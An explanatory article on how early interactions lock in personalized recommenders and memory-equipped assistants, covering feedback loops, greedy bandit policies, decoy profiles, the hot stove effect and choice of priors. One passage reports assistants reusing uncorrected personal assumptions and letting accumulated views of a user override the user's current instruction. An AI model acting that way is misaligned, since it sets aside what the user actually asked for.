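# Path dependence from early interactions in personalized AI systems

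## How personalized systems learn about a new user, and what early lock-in means

Path dependence from early interactions means that a personalized system would later give the same person different results if that person's first few sessions had gone differently. Most of the research concerns recommender systems, which are software that works out which items suit an individual best (Castells and Jannach, 2023, *Recommender Systems*). Shops, music services and video sites use them. More recently, the same issue has arisen with assistants built on large language models, because many of these now keep notes about a user between conversations.

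Either kind of system holds a user profile, meaning whatever it stores or computes about one user and uses to choose what to show or say. The profile may be a list of numbers or a page of text. It is empty or nearly empty when somebody signs up, and the system has to fill it from very little evidence. An early signal is a click, purchase, rating or remark from the first sessions that changes the profile. Some early signals are accidental, meaning they reflect no lasting preference of the user, such as a gift purchase or activity from an evening when a cousin borrowed the account. Later evidence sometimes corrects the effect of an accidental signal quickly and sometimes does not, and the two cases can look alike from the outside.

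### The feedback loop

Suppose a woman opens an account at an online bookshop. The shop has no history for her, so the first page shows whatever sells well. She searches for a book about dinosaurs, a present for her nephew, and buys it. The shop records the purchase and updates her profile, and the next page shows more dinosaur books and other children's books. One of them looks funny, so she clicks on it, and the shop records that too. She mostly reads crime fiction, but the shop hasn't shown her any, so her record contains no reaction to it.

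In this cycle, called the feedback loop, the profile determines what the user sees, and the user's reactions update the profile. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides the loop into collecting data from users, fitting a model to the data, and showing users the model's recommendations. The fitted model is usually written as a function f(u, i) that estimates the value of item i to user u, and the system shows the items with the highest estimates.

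The data may be explicit, such as a star rating, or implicit, such as a purchase or an hour of viewing. Implicit signals are far more plentiful but much harder to interpret. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a recommender for television shows from viewing records alone. They note that a purchase may be a gift, that the television may be on while the viewer sleeps, and that someone who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it.

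Their remedy separates preference from confidence. A show gets a preference of 1 if the user has watched it and 0 if not. The confidence in that value is c = 1 + αr, where r is the number of times the user watched the show and α is a constant; 40 worked well. With α = 40, a show watched once has a weight of 41 and an unwatched show has a weight of 1, so a single accidental viewing noticeably affects the profile. But a series watched ten times has a weight of 401, nearly ten times that of the accidental viewing.

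That helps only if the system receives the other evidence. Users can react only to what they are shown, a limitation that Chen and colleagues call exposure bias. If a user never sees an item, the system has no record of her reaction to it, even if she would have liked it. Many models treat a missing record as weak evidence of dislike, so the bookshop may even rank crime fiction lower because it never showed her any.

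The system rarely learns only from what it recommends, though. Castells and Jannach point out that users also find items through search, browsing and front pages. A crime reader who searches for a detective's name gives the system the evidence it was missing. How long the dinosaur recommendations last probably depends a good deal on the share of her activity that comes through these other routes.

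### Cold start and exploration

Cold start is the period in which a system has too little history to distinguish a new user's tastes from chance. Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2025) also use the term for new items in *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, but early profiles concern new users.

The period in which a system learns about a new user can be short. In *Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm*, Gusak, Sukhorukov and Frolov (2025) trained four standard recommenders on each of four public datasets, then gave the trained models only N interactions from each test user's history. Recommendation quality rose with N and levelled off after 4 to 12 interactions, depending on the dataset and the model. On a set of film ratings, every model needed between 4 and 6. On Amazon's beauty products, a model that reads interactions in sequence needed 12, and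 the other three needed 4. A news recommender in *Intent-Driven Semantic ID Generation for Grounded Conversational News Recommendation* (2026) uses a similar threshold, supplementing a user's behaviour with other profile data until the user has 10 interactions. Cold-start users make up 20–30% of its production traffic.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show that a dozen interactions are enough to correct a misleading start. Gusak and colleagues drew the N interactions at random from a user's whole record. A real new user's first ten interactions happen close together, may all belong to one shopping trip, and depend partly on what the system displayed. Average quality can also level off while the system still describes a particular user badly.

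At each step the system can exploit, by showing what the current profile rates best, or explore, by showing something else to learn about the user. Putting one crime novel on the bookshop's page is exploration. The novel takes a slot from another dinosaur book, which the current profile rates higher, but it provides the first evidence about the user's interest in crime fiction. Researchers often study this trade-off as a bandit problem (named after the slot machine), in which the system chooses repeatedly and gets feedback only on the option it chose.

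A greedy policy always exploits and never deliberately explores. Castells and Jannach classify all the classical recommendation algorithms they review as greedy, and they warn that a system that keeps operating this way can get stuck in its own assumptions. Under some conditions, a greedy policy provably stays with a worse option forever.

### The same loop in an assistant with memory

An assistant follows the same loop, with text instead of scores. After a conversation, the system writes facts or a summary into a memory store, a set of records about the user that it keeps between conversations. It then places some or all of those records in the prompt (the text the model receives before it answers) in later conversations. The underlying language model need not change. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed loop here too, in which the stored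 picture of the user shapes the reply, the reply shapes what the user does next, and the user's behavior refines the picture.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) contrasts the clicks, follows and viewing time that a social network records with the requests, corrections and disclosures that an assistant receives. It also notes that one assistant may help the same person with work, shopping and relationships, so an inference from one setting can affect advice in another. A bookshop's mistake about a customer's interests, by contrast, affects only its own recommendations.

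A user can correct a wrong inference, for example by telling the assistant that a book was for a nephew, but may not do so. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, ran 300 simulated users through 80 sessions each. They sent the same requests to an assistant that could consult its session summaries and to one that could not. The assistant with memory used a personal detail from an earlier session in 38% of its replies, often taking it for granted instead of asking. The users usually did not challenge these details. Few of the details were wrong, but the wrong ones often went uncorrected, entered the next summary, and came up again when the model next inferred the user's attributes.

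A language model played these users, so the rates may not carry over to people. In a pilot, eight human participants also left most such details uncorrected, but they were told not to state their personal attributes, which discourages correction.

The rule for updating the store can also favour early entries. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) uses a test prompt with instructions to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicts them, to imitate deployed memory systems. Under that rule, an early mistake stays in the store if the user never mentions it, even without further evidence to support it.

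### Path dependence and lock-in

The vocabulary of path dependence comes from economics. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events in the distant past, including chance events, can have an important influence on the outcome. In his example, the typewriter keyboard, Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error so that the typebars would clash less often, and Remington's mechanics nearly finished the layout in 1873. By the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs without typebars were appearing. Then touch typing arrived, already adapted to Remington's keyboard. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which led more typists to learn the same layout, and by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

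Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) models this sort of story. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive in random order. Half lean towards A and half towards B, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version in which an adopter's favourite starts with a payoff of 10 and the alternative with 8, and each technology gains 1 for every ten earlier adoptions of it. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who lean towards B do better with A, so everyone chooses it from then on. B could have won just as easily if the adopters had arrived in a different order. If payoffs fell with adoption instead, a lead would correct itself and the early order would stop mattering.

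Recommenders also have increasing returns, but of a different kind. Each new typist who learned QWERTY made QWERTY machines more useful. Showing the bookshop's customer more dinosaur books only gives the system more data on them, without making them any better for her, and it still has no data on her interest in crime fiction. This gives some reason for optimism, because a few well-placed crime novels can undo the dinosaur books' lead, while a few better keyboards could not have undone QWERTY's in 1895.

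In a personalized system, path dependence means that the same user would get different later outcomes if early events had been different. The difference may fade. Lock-in is path dependence that does not fade within the time that matters, even though the system could have obtained the evidence to correct it. A customer who buys one gift and never returns is therefore not a case of lock-in, because no system could have obtained that evidence. David (2007), in *Path dependence*, draws a related distinction in economics between path dependence in general and lock-in to an inefficient result.

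"Lock-in" has a narrower meaning in some recent work on assistants. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) defines "relational schema lock-in" as an assistant letting its accumulated understanding of a user override the user's current instruction without permission. This is a separate fault because it can happen even when that understanding is accurate.

### Where an early signal can persist

An early signal can have a lasting effect on the system's estimate of the user, the data the system later collects, or the user's own tastes and habits. Each of these effects needs a different fix.

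How long an early interaction affects a user's profile depends on how the system calculates or updates that profile. If the profile is a plain average over purchases, one gift among a hundred purchases counts for one percent. But a system that records the gift as a sentence in a memory store may give it as much weight in the second year as in the first week, if nothing contradicts it.

Persistence in the data is harder to see. New evidence would change the estimate, but the system keeps choosing items that don't produce any. By then, deleting the dinosaur purchase may not be enough, because the record also contains the clicks that followed it.

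The user may also change. Someone who sees enough dinosaur books may come to like them. This is called a preference shift, a change in what the user wants and not just in the system's estimate of it, so resetting the profile would not undo it.

A study of chatbot logs suggests that users can form habits quickly. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 users through about 140,000 conversations. Regular users settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five sessions, though their tasks kept changing. The study also tracked thirteen common words and phrases, including "please" and "can you". People who used one of these in their first five sessions used it 5.7 to 49.4 times more often in later sessions than people who had not. For two arbitrary controls, the letter b and a comma, the ratio was a little over two.

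Some of this must reflect personality, since polite people say "please" both at first and later on. The association remained after a statistical adjustment for each user's general tendencies, but Zhu and colleagues say their data cannot establish cause. The habits were also not permanent. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became about as varied as a beginner's.

### The counterfactual comparison

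One user's history cannot show the effect of an early accident, because nobody sees what would have happened to that user without it. A counterfactual comparison fills this gap by running the same user or scripted account with different early signals but identical later behaviour. At the bookshop, one account might begin with the dinosaur book and the other with a crime novel, after which both act as the same crime reader. After n further interactions, the tester measures the remaining difference D(n), such as the share of recommended titles that the two accounts do not have in common, and plots it against n.

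Arthur applied the same logic to markets. By his definition, small early events have no lasting effect on a process if the gap between market shares under two different histories goes to zero as adoptions accumulate.

If the curve falls to zero, the path dependence faded. If it levels off above zero and stays there for as long as matters, the early signals have left a lasting difference, which counts as lock-in if correcting evidence was within reach. The same kind of profile can produce either shape. Suppose the profile is the share of purchases in each category. If the twins buy exactly the same books after the first one, their profiles differ by 1/n after n purchases in all, which is ten percentage points at ten purchases and one point at a hundred. If each twin instead buys only from its own page, and the first twin's page never offers crime fiction, that twin never makes the purchases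 that would have closed the gap, and the curve can level off above zero.

The example also shows that "identical later behaviour" must be defined carefully. A script that buys a fixed list of books, whatever the page offers, tests only whether the estimate recovers. If the script instead has fixed tastes and chooses from what the page offers, the collected data can diverge as well. Experimenters can't use either script to detect a change in the user; for that, they have to randomly assign real people to different first sessions and compare the groups.

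Live systems randomize and their stock changes, so even two accounts with the same beginning will drift apart a little. Differences between accounts with different beginnings should be measured against this gap. How quickly those differences fade also matters. Zhu and colleagues excluded users with three or fewer sessions, and the median remaining user still had only 8. A difference that takes fifty sessions to fade will still be present at the last session of most of these users.

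A profile that has stayed the same since the first week may be correct. If the customer had bought a crime novel first and still saw crime fiction two years later, the early guess would have been good. The test is whether her twin, who started with dinosaurs, eventually sees crime fiction too.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised a similar objection about QWERTY. According to Puffert, they argued that the case for the rival Dvorak keyboard rested on dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that found an advantage of 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert answers that they never dealt with David's account of how typing instruction favoured QWERTY. QWERTY may well have become the standard by chance, even if it was nearly as good as Dvorak.

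Agreement between the twin accounts does not prove that a profile is right, either. Both may end up with the same page of bestsellers, since Chen and colleagues report that recommenders tend to push popular items even more than their popularity warrants. D(n) would then be zero even though the results didn't suit the crime reader, so a tester also has to measure how well each account's results fit the tastes in the script.

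## Working out when an early accident becomes permanent

If a system is simple enough, the curve D(n) can be worked out by hand. The curve depends mostly on whether the system keeps collecting evidence about the things it currently rates low.

### A system with no right answer

The Pólya urn is a standard model of a process in which early steps matter more than later ones. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. In a recommender, red balls stand for past clicks on crime fiction and blue balls for past clicks on dinosaur books. The system picks each new item's topic with probability equal to that topic's share of the balls, and the user clicks on whatever appears.

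Before the first draw, the expected final share of red is 1/2. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and red's share is 2/3. Later draws move the share up or down, but its expected change at each draw is zero. With r red balls out of n, the expected share after the next draw is (r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1), which simplifies to r/n. So the expected final share is also 2/3, and one click has moved it by about 17 percentage points. When the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, a red draw moves the expected final share from 1/2 to 51/101, or by about half a percentage point.

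If two accounts differ only in their first click, the expected share of crime fiction is 2/3 for one and 1/3 for the other, and this gap never shrinks. Each account's clicks depend on what its own page offers, so later clicks don't bring the two profiles together. The first click doesn't determine where a single account ends up, though, since a quarter of those that begin with a click on crime fiction end up with less than half crime fiction.

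The user clicks on everything, so no mixture suits her better than another, and none of these outcomes is a mistake. The path dependence is permanent, but it isn't lock-in, because there is no error to correct.

Suppose instead that she clicks on 60% of the crime novels she sees and 40% of the dinosaur books, and that the system adds a ball only when she clicks. Both topics keep appearing, so the system keeps learning about both, and the share of crime fiction slowly tends to 100% whatever happened first. In the long run, the number of dinosaur clicks grows as the 2/3 power of the number of crime clicks, so the ratio of dinosaur clicks to crime clicks halves only when crime clicks grow eightfold. An early accident fades in this system, but the customer could easily lose interest in the shop before it does.

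### Two topics and a greedy policy

A greedy policy behaves very differently with the same user. Suppose the shop first shows her k trial items from each topic and records each topic's click rate. It then always shows items from the topic with the higher observed rate, updating that rate after every item.

Suppose she happens to click on none of the k crime novels and at least one of the k dinosaur books. Crime fiction then has an observed click rate of zero. The rate for dinosaur books stays above zero, because further misses can lower it but never to zero. The shop therefore never shows crime fiction again. The chance of no crime clicks is 0.4^k, and the chance of at least one dinosaur click is 1 − 0.6^k, so the probability of this outcome is 0.4^k × (1 − 0.6^k).

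| Trial items per topic (k) | Chance that crime fiction disappears this way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 10.2% |
| 3 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.9% |

This is lock-in in the full sense, since recommending just one more crime novel could supply the missing evidence. With k = 1, a click on that novel would raise the observed rate for crime novels from 0 to 1/2, above the long-run rate of 40% for dinosaur books.

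The formula gives a lower bound because it counts only one way of losing the better topic, so the table may overstate how close five trial items come to solving the problem. With k = 1, for example, she ignores both trial items 24% of the time. If the shop breaks ties at random, dinosaur books get the first click in 40% of those cases, and crime fiction is then stuck at zero as before. This adds 9.6 points, bringing the chance of losing the better topic to at least 25.6%.

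The larger omission is that the shop can abandon crime fiction for good even if she clicks on some of the crime novels. With k = 5, she clicks on exactly one of the five 7.7% of the time, which gives crime fiction an observed rate of 20%. The shop will then return to it only if the running rate for dinosaur books, whose true rate is 40%, falls to 20%. A random-walk calculation gives a probability of about 62% that the running rate stays above 20% forever from the fifth item on. Adding this case raises the bound for k = 5 from 0.9% to about 5.7%. For k = 3, the matching case raises it from 5.0% to about 10%.

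*Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves a much stronger bound when the two options are close in quality. The lower bound on the probability of failure then falls only as 1/√N, where N is the number of initial samples of each option. Going from 25 samples to 100 halves this bound, while the bound from all-zero samples falls almost to zero. When the gap in quality is large compared with √(log T/N), where T is the total number of choices, the initial samples identify the better option with high probability. A few trial items therefore protect well against large mistakes but poorly against small ones, which also do less harm per item.

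In the bookshop, the gap is 0.2 clicks per item, so a locked-in customer loses about 200 clicks over 1,000 items. If 16% of customers are locked in, the average loss is 32 clicks per customer. That average could look tolerable on a dashboard even though the locked-in customers get the wrong books indefinitely.

These figures assume the shop relies on raw click rates. A shop that starts from a prior estimate and adjusts it only slightly after a few misses would drop crime fiction less readily.

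### Decoys

Real systems usually assume that the click rates of different options are related, for example that a reader who likes one detective novel will probably like others. This structure can keep a greedy policy from getting stuck on a worse option, because results for one option then give information about the rest. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies exactly when it does.

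In the basic model, a system chooses repeatedly among K options. It has a list of possible profiles, each of which gives the average result of every option, and one profile on the list is true. After each choice, the system uses least squares to find the profile that best fits all the results so far, then picks the option with the best average result in that profile.

A decoy is a wrong profile that correctly predicts the results of the option it recommends. Let f* be the true profile and a* its best option. A profile f_dec with best option a_dec is a decoy if f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*). In the bookshop, the true profile has a click rate of 60% for crime fiction and 40% for dinosaur books. A profile with the same rate for dinosaur books but only 20% for crime fiction is a decoy. A shop that uses it shows dinosaur books and gets clicks on 40% of them, as predicted, so it has no reason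 to change the profile.

A problem is self-identifiable if it has no decoys, meaning that knowing the true average result of any inferior option is enough to tell that it is inferior. Suppose the shop knew that the two click rates always add up to 100%. A 40% rate for dinosaur books would then imply 60% for crime fiction, and the shop would switch without first showing any crime novels.

Both halves of the theorem concern regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy policy's expected regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ)² × O(log t), whatever data it started with. T₀ is the number of trial rounds, and Γ is the smallest non-zero difference, on any option, between the true profile and another profile on the list. Because log t grows more slowly than t, the average regret per round goes to zero.

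If a decoy exists and the system starts with one sample of each option, the greedy policy has a positive probability of choosing the decoy's option in every later round. Expected regret then grows in proportion to t, as it did in the bookshop.

To prove the first half, Slivkins and colleagues suppose that the system keeps choosing an inferior option. After roughly K/Γ² such choices, ignoring logarithmic factors, the option's average result is very probably within Γ/2 of its true value. Profiles that give the option a different value then fit the data worse than the true profile does, so the best-fitting profile must give it the correct value. Without decoys, every profile that does so rates some other option higher, so the system stops choosing the inferior one.

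The second half requires two events. First, by bad luck, the single trial result for each of the other options must land close to what the decoy predicts, so that the decoy fits best. Second, the running average for the decoy's own option must stay close to its true value forever, which amounts to the system measuring its chosen option accurately. The two events are independent because the first concerns only the other options and the second concerns only the decoy's option. Each has a positive probability, and when both happen, the system is trapped.

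The theorem assumes that the lists of options and profiles are finite, that the true profile is on the list, and that each profile has a single best option. It also assumes that average results don't change over time, which rules out models in which tastes change, and that results vary around their averages with normally distributed noise. Slivkins and colleagues also prove a version for discrete results such as clicks, which needs more than one initial sample of each option, and extend part of the theorem to infinite lists of profiles.

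The guaranteed probability of failure can be extremely small. The bound is e^(−O(K/Γ²)), where Γ now measures how far the decoy differs from other profiles. If the unspecified constant in the exponent were 1, two options and a Γ of 0.2 would give e^(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². A designer therefore can't use this bound to estimate the risk realistically. The theorem shows which problems can trap a greedy policy, but how often this happens has to be calculated directly or simulated. In the two-topic shop with one trial item for each topic, direct calculation gives a failure probability of at least a quarter.

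Slivkins and colleagues show that decoys exist for almost all instances of several standard problems, including one in which an option's value is a weighted sum of its attributes. Suppose each book is either long (+1) or short (−1) and either grim (+1) or light (−1), and a reader's true weights are 0.75 for length and 0.25 for grimness. Her best book is long and grim, with a score of 1, while a long, light book scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A profile with weights of 0.25 for length and −0.25 for grimness ranks the long, light book first and predicts a score of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, exactly what the shop will observe. The profile underestimates her liking for long books and wrongly treats grimness as a drawback, but the results of its own recommendations never contradict it.

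Self-identifiable problems are easy for greedy policies and for other methods too. Slivkins and colleagues prove that any algorithm succeeds on them as long as it avoids options that the data have already shown to be inferior.

### When greedy choice succeeds

So far the shop has faced the same choice every time. In practice, the available items and the user's circumstances change, which can make a greedy policy try things it would otherwise have avoided.

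In one model that Slivkins and colleagues analyse, a fixed set of weights describes the user's tastes, and the context, meaning the information available before each choice, consists of the candidate items' attributes, which vary from round to round. They show that no decoys exist if every slot in the list of candidates can hold items varied enough to cover all the attributes, whatever the other slots hold. This is because sometimes every candidate has some attribute the system hasn't learned about yet, so the system learns something even from a greedy choice. A rotating stock of very different books can therefore provide some of the exploration a book recommender needs.

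Decoys can return when an attribute appears in only one option. Slivkins and colleagues construct such a case, in which that option never changes. A system that wrongly believes the user dislikes the attribute can always choose something else, and its other choices provide no evidence about that belief. The bookshop comes close to this case if it keeps all its crime fiction behind one link and never puts any among the other candidates.

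The structure must also let the system generalize far enough. If the system assumes only that similar items get similar reactions, decoys are again the usual case, even with varied contexts, because learning precisely how someone reacts to dinosaur books reveals little about very different books.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, judge greedy choice more favourably. They were interested in settings where exploration is expensive or unethical, such as giving a patient a treatment that the doctor doesn't believe is best. In their model, a different person arrives at each step with a context vector X, which might hold medical or browsing history. Option i has its own unknown weights βᵢ, and its result for that person is Xᵀβᵢ plus noise.

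Their main condition, covariate diversity, requires contexts to vary even among people for whom one option currently looks better. Formally, there must be a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}] is at least λ₀. The indicator 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} keeps only the contexts on one side of a dividing line, and a positive smallest eigenvalue means those contexts vary in every direction.

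For example, suppose the context is a single number X, which is +1 in the evening and −1 in the morning with equal probability, and each of two topics has an appeal of X times its own weight. The topic with the larger estimated weight looks better in the evening, and the other looks better in the morning. The system therefore shows each topic half the time, however wrong its estimates are, and so corrects them.

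For two options, Bastani and colleagues prove that a greedy policy's expected regret over T people grows only as log T, the best rate any algorithm can achieve. The proof assumes covariate diversity, contexts drawn independently from a fixed distribution, bounded contexts and weights, and not too many near-ties between the options. Under covariate diversity, the greedy policy chooses each option with a probability of at least λ₀/x_max² at every step, where x_max is the maximum length of a context vector, and the people who receive each option vary enough to reveal all of its weights.

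However, the condition excludes a constant term, which a user profile needs to represent a general liking for a topic, regardless of the time of day or other context. With this term, the system in the morning-and-evening example could estimate that crime fiction is worse at all hours and never show it. The bookshop needs to learn a customer's overall taste for crime fiction, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

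Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy policy still succeeds with some probability without covariate diversity or with more than two options. Their lower bound on that probability rises with more initial samples and a larger margin between good and bad options, and falls with more noise and more options. All of these affect the risk of "dropping a good arm" early on. As the noise goes to zero, the greedy policy succeeds whenever the initial samples are varied enough to determine the weights.

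Single clicks are far from that limit. A topic with a 60% click rate produces ones and zeros with a standard deviation of about 0.49, more than twice the 0.2 gap between the bookshop's topics. A customer who writes that she mostly reads crime fiction gives a much less noisy signal, and a greedy policy could probably rely on a few such statements.

Bastani and colleagues also ran simulations with two options and 10,000 steps, averaged over 1,000 randomly generated problems. With covariate diversity, the greedy policy beat several standard algorithms that explore. After they added a constant term, it did very badly on average because it failed completely in some runs, though it succeeded in many others. Their own procedure starts greedily and switches to deliberate exploration when the data for some option look too thin. With the constant term, it switched in 69 of 1,000 runs in one setting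 and 139 in another, which gives a rough idea of how often greedy choice alone was not enough.

The next tests used four sets of medical data. The greedy policy did as well as or better than the exploring algorithms on two of them, which covered brain recordings and eye movements. It got stuck on the third, which covered fetal heart rate. On the fourth, which covered doses of the blood thinner warfarin, it had the best average result but never gave any patient the high dose, so it was wrong for every patient who needed that dose. There were few such patients, so these errors barely lowered its average over the period tested.

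Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison across 524 public datasets in which the greedy policy outperformed a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. This is good evidence that greedy choice often works when a system learns from a stream of varied cases, but weaker evidence about one new user's profile, which lacks that variety.

### The hot stove effect

In all of these traps, the lasting error is an underestimate of something the system has stopped showing. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described this asymmetry in people and organizations and called it the hot stove effect. Learners repeat what has worked, so they become biased against alternatives that at first look worse than they are. If an option looks better than it is, the learner tries it again and corrects the error. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*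 traces the name to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on a stove lid again, even a cold one.

The gift of a dinosaur book made the shop overestimate the customer's interest in dinosaurs. That error tends to correct itself, because the shop shows her more dinosaur books, records how often she ignores them, and lowers its estimate towards the true 40%. But if an unlucky trial has left the estimate for crime fiction at zero, 40% is still high enough for the shop to keep showing her dinosaur books instead, so its error about crime fiction remains.

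The bias can appear even if the learner only samples an option less after a bad start, without abandoning it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) analyses an example in which the option's results follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative, and finally averages all the samples.

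If the first two samples average +1, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17, because ten new samples swamp the lucky start. If they average −1, the expected final average is −2/3, because one new sample barely dilutes the unlucky start. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the errors don't cancel. Across all starts, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative average. For a learner who takes k samples first, then h more after a good start or l more after a bad one, with zero as the dividing line and σ as the standard deviation, the bias is

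−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)].

The bias is proportional to σ. It disappears when the learner samples equally after good and bad starts (h = l).

More careful statistics remove only part of the problem. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who start with a correct prior and account for the size of each sample. Their estimates are right on average, but when the prior and the results are both normally distributed, more than half of these learners end up with estimates below the prior mean. The average is still right because a few large overestimates offset the many small underestimates. A company that checks only whether its profiles are right on average could therefore miss that most of them underrate something.

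Denrell's bias fades if the learner keeps sampling and weights all its evidence equally, because its average then converges on the true value. Many systems give recent results more weight so they can follow changing tastes, and in those systems the bias can last indefinitely.

*Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa, Gaissmaier and Liljeholm, 2022) uses a standard learner of this kind. After each result, the new estimate is (1 − α) times the old estimate plus α times the result. The learner then chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × estimate), so a larger β means stronger exploitation. In the paper's task, a safe option always pays 1, while a risky option pays 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1. The learner nevertheless ends up preferring the safe option if α(β + 1) is greater than 2.

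With α = 0.5, the threshold is β = 3. A learner at that setting still picks the lower-rated option about 18% of the time when the two estimates are half a point apart, so it is far from greedy. Occasional tries aren't enough, because one poor result sharply lowers the risky option's estimate, and the learner then takes a while to try it again. With α = 0.1, each result matters less and the threshold rises to β = 19.

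Slower learning therefore helps, as Denrell and March also found, but they point out that a learner slow to reject good options after a bad start is also slow to reject bad ones. In the bookshop, a profile that keeps recommending crime fiction after a few misses will also keep recommending dinosaur books for longer after the nephew's birthday.

Experiments with people suggest that the effect is real but often temporary. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, had about 600 participants draw coloured balls from two bags with identical contents. The computer chose the bag for the first 16 draws, taking 12 from one and 4 from the other, which led people to believe that the bags differed. Participants then chose freely for 84 draws. In the first experiment, one colour won points and the other did nothing. On average, participants initially perceived a difference of 10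 to 13 percentage points between the bags. By the end, the difference was 2 to 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

In the second experiment, one colour lost points. When losses were common, the perceived difference fell from 14 points to 1. When losses were rare, it fell only from 9 points to 7 and remained statistically significant, though by the last draw participants' choices no longer showed a clear preference for either bag. People who seldom lost had little reason to try the other bag. Users of a recommender whose suggestions are usually acceptable are in a similar position, because they have few complaints and little reason to look for what is missing.

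## Choosing starting assumptions and first questions

The greedy bookshop dropped crime fiction so easily because it treated its first few click rates as accurate. Real systems usually start with an assumption about a new user, which designers can base on overall sales, the averages of similar users, a questionnaire, or data from elsewhere. Any of these will probably improve the first page for most people, but each makes its own kind of error about some users. How long an error lasts depends on how much weight the system gives the assumption compared with the user's own behaviour.

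### How strong the assumption should be

A prior is a system's estimate before it has any evidence about the user, together with how certain that estimate is. For click rates, the usual choice is a Beta distribution. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior works as if the system had already recorded *a* clicks and *b* misses, so after *s* clicks on *n* items, the estimated rate, called the posterior mean, is (*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

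The same customer as before clicks on 60% of crime novels and 40% of dinosaur books, and the shop always shows the topic with the higher posterior mean. She happens to ignore her first crime novel and click on her first dinosaur book. With a Beta(1,1) prior, the estimated click rate falls to 1/3 for crime novels and rises to 2/3 for dinosaur books. As the shop shows more dinosaur books, their estimate tends to 0.40, which is still above 1/3. A random-walk calculation gives a chance of about 44% that the dinosaur estimate never falls as low as 1/3 and the shop therefore never shows crime fiction again.

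With a Beta(3,3) prior, the same two results give estimates of 3/7, or 0.43, for crime fiction and 0.57 for dinosaur books. The dinosaur estimate must eventually fall below 0.43, so the shop is certain to return to crime fiction. About a fifth of the time, she ignores the next three dinosaur books and the shop returns right after them. But some runs of dinosaur books are very long, so the average run is between 40 and 50 books. If she then ignores the next crime novel too, the crime estimate falls to 3/8, or 0.375, and the shop might never return to the topic.

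A stronger prior makes this less likely. With Beta(10,10), the estimate for crime fiction falls below 0.40 only after six straight misses or a longer unlucky run that includes some clicks. The chance of this ever happening is less than 3%.

However, a system with a strong prior learns slowly about unusual users. Suppose another customer never clicks on dinosaur books. After she ignores six of them, a shop with a Beta(1,1) prior estimates her click rate at 0.125, while a shop with a Beta(10,10) prior estimates it at 0.385. With a Beta(a,b) prior, the estimate is halfway between the prior mean and the observed rate after the system has shown a + b items. For Beta(10,10) that takes 20 items, more than the 4 to 12 interactions after which recommendation quality levelled off in Gusak and colleagues' tests.

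A strong prior protects crime fiction here only because its mean of 0.5 is higher than the true rate for dinosaur books. If the shop starts both topics at Beta(30,70), with a mean of 0.30, a single early click on a dinosaur book can keep the shop from ever showing a crime novel. For a topic the system hasn't tried, a strong prior with a low mean is therefore worse than a weak one, so it matters where the mean comes from.

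### Starting with popular items

A shop can show bestsellers without knowing anything about the customer. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024) add in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* that a new user is likely to know popular items and so can rate them. But most people like these items, so the ratings provide little information. If 95% of customers like a thriller, learning that a new customer likes it too barely distinguishes her from anyone else. The shop can then mistake a customer with unusual tastes for an average one, and her clicks on the bestsellers will seem to confirm that she is average.

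How many people this affects depends on the market. In *How to compose product pages to enhance the new users' interest*, Silva, Carvalho and colleagues (2019) listed the 100 most popular, best-rated and most recent items in four datasets. In the two shopping datasets, about 40% to 60% of users had none of these items in their history. The lists of popular items did much better on the two film datasets, where people mostly watch well-known titles.

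Their alternative still gives every new user the same list, but chooses items to cover as many past users as possible. It picks the item that the most past users consumed, removes those users from the count, and repeats this with the remaining users. A second version first divides past users into clusters and does this within each one. With ten recommendations on a DVD dataset, the clustered version did about twice as well as the usual lists. On the film datasets, the differences were not statistically significant.

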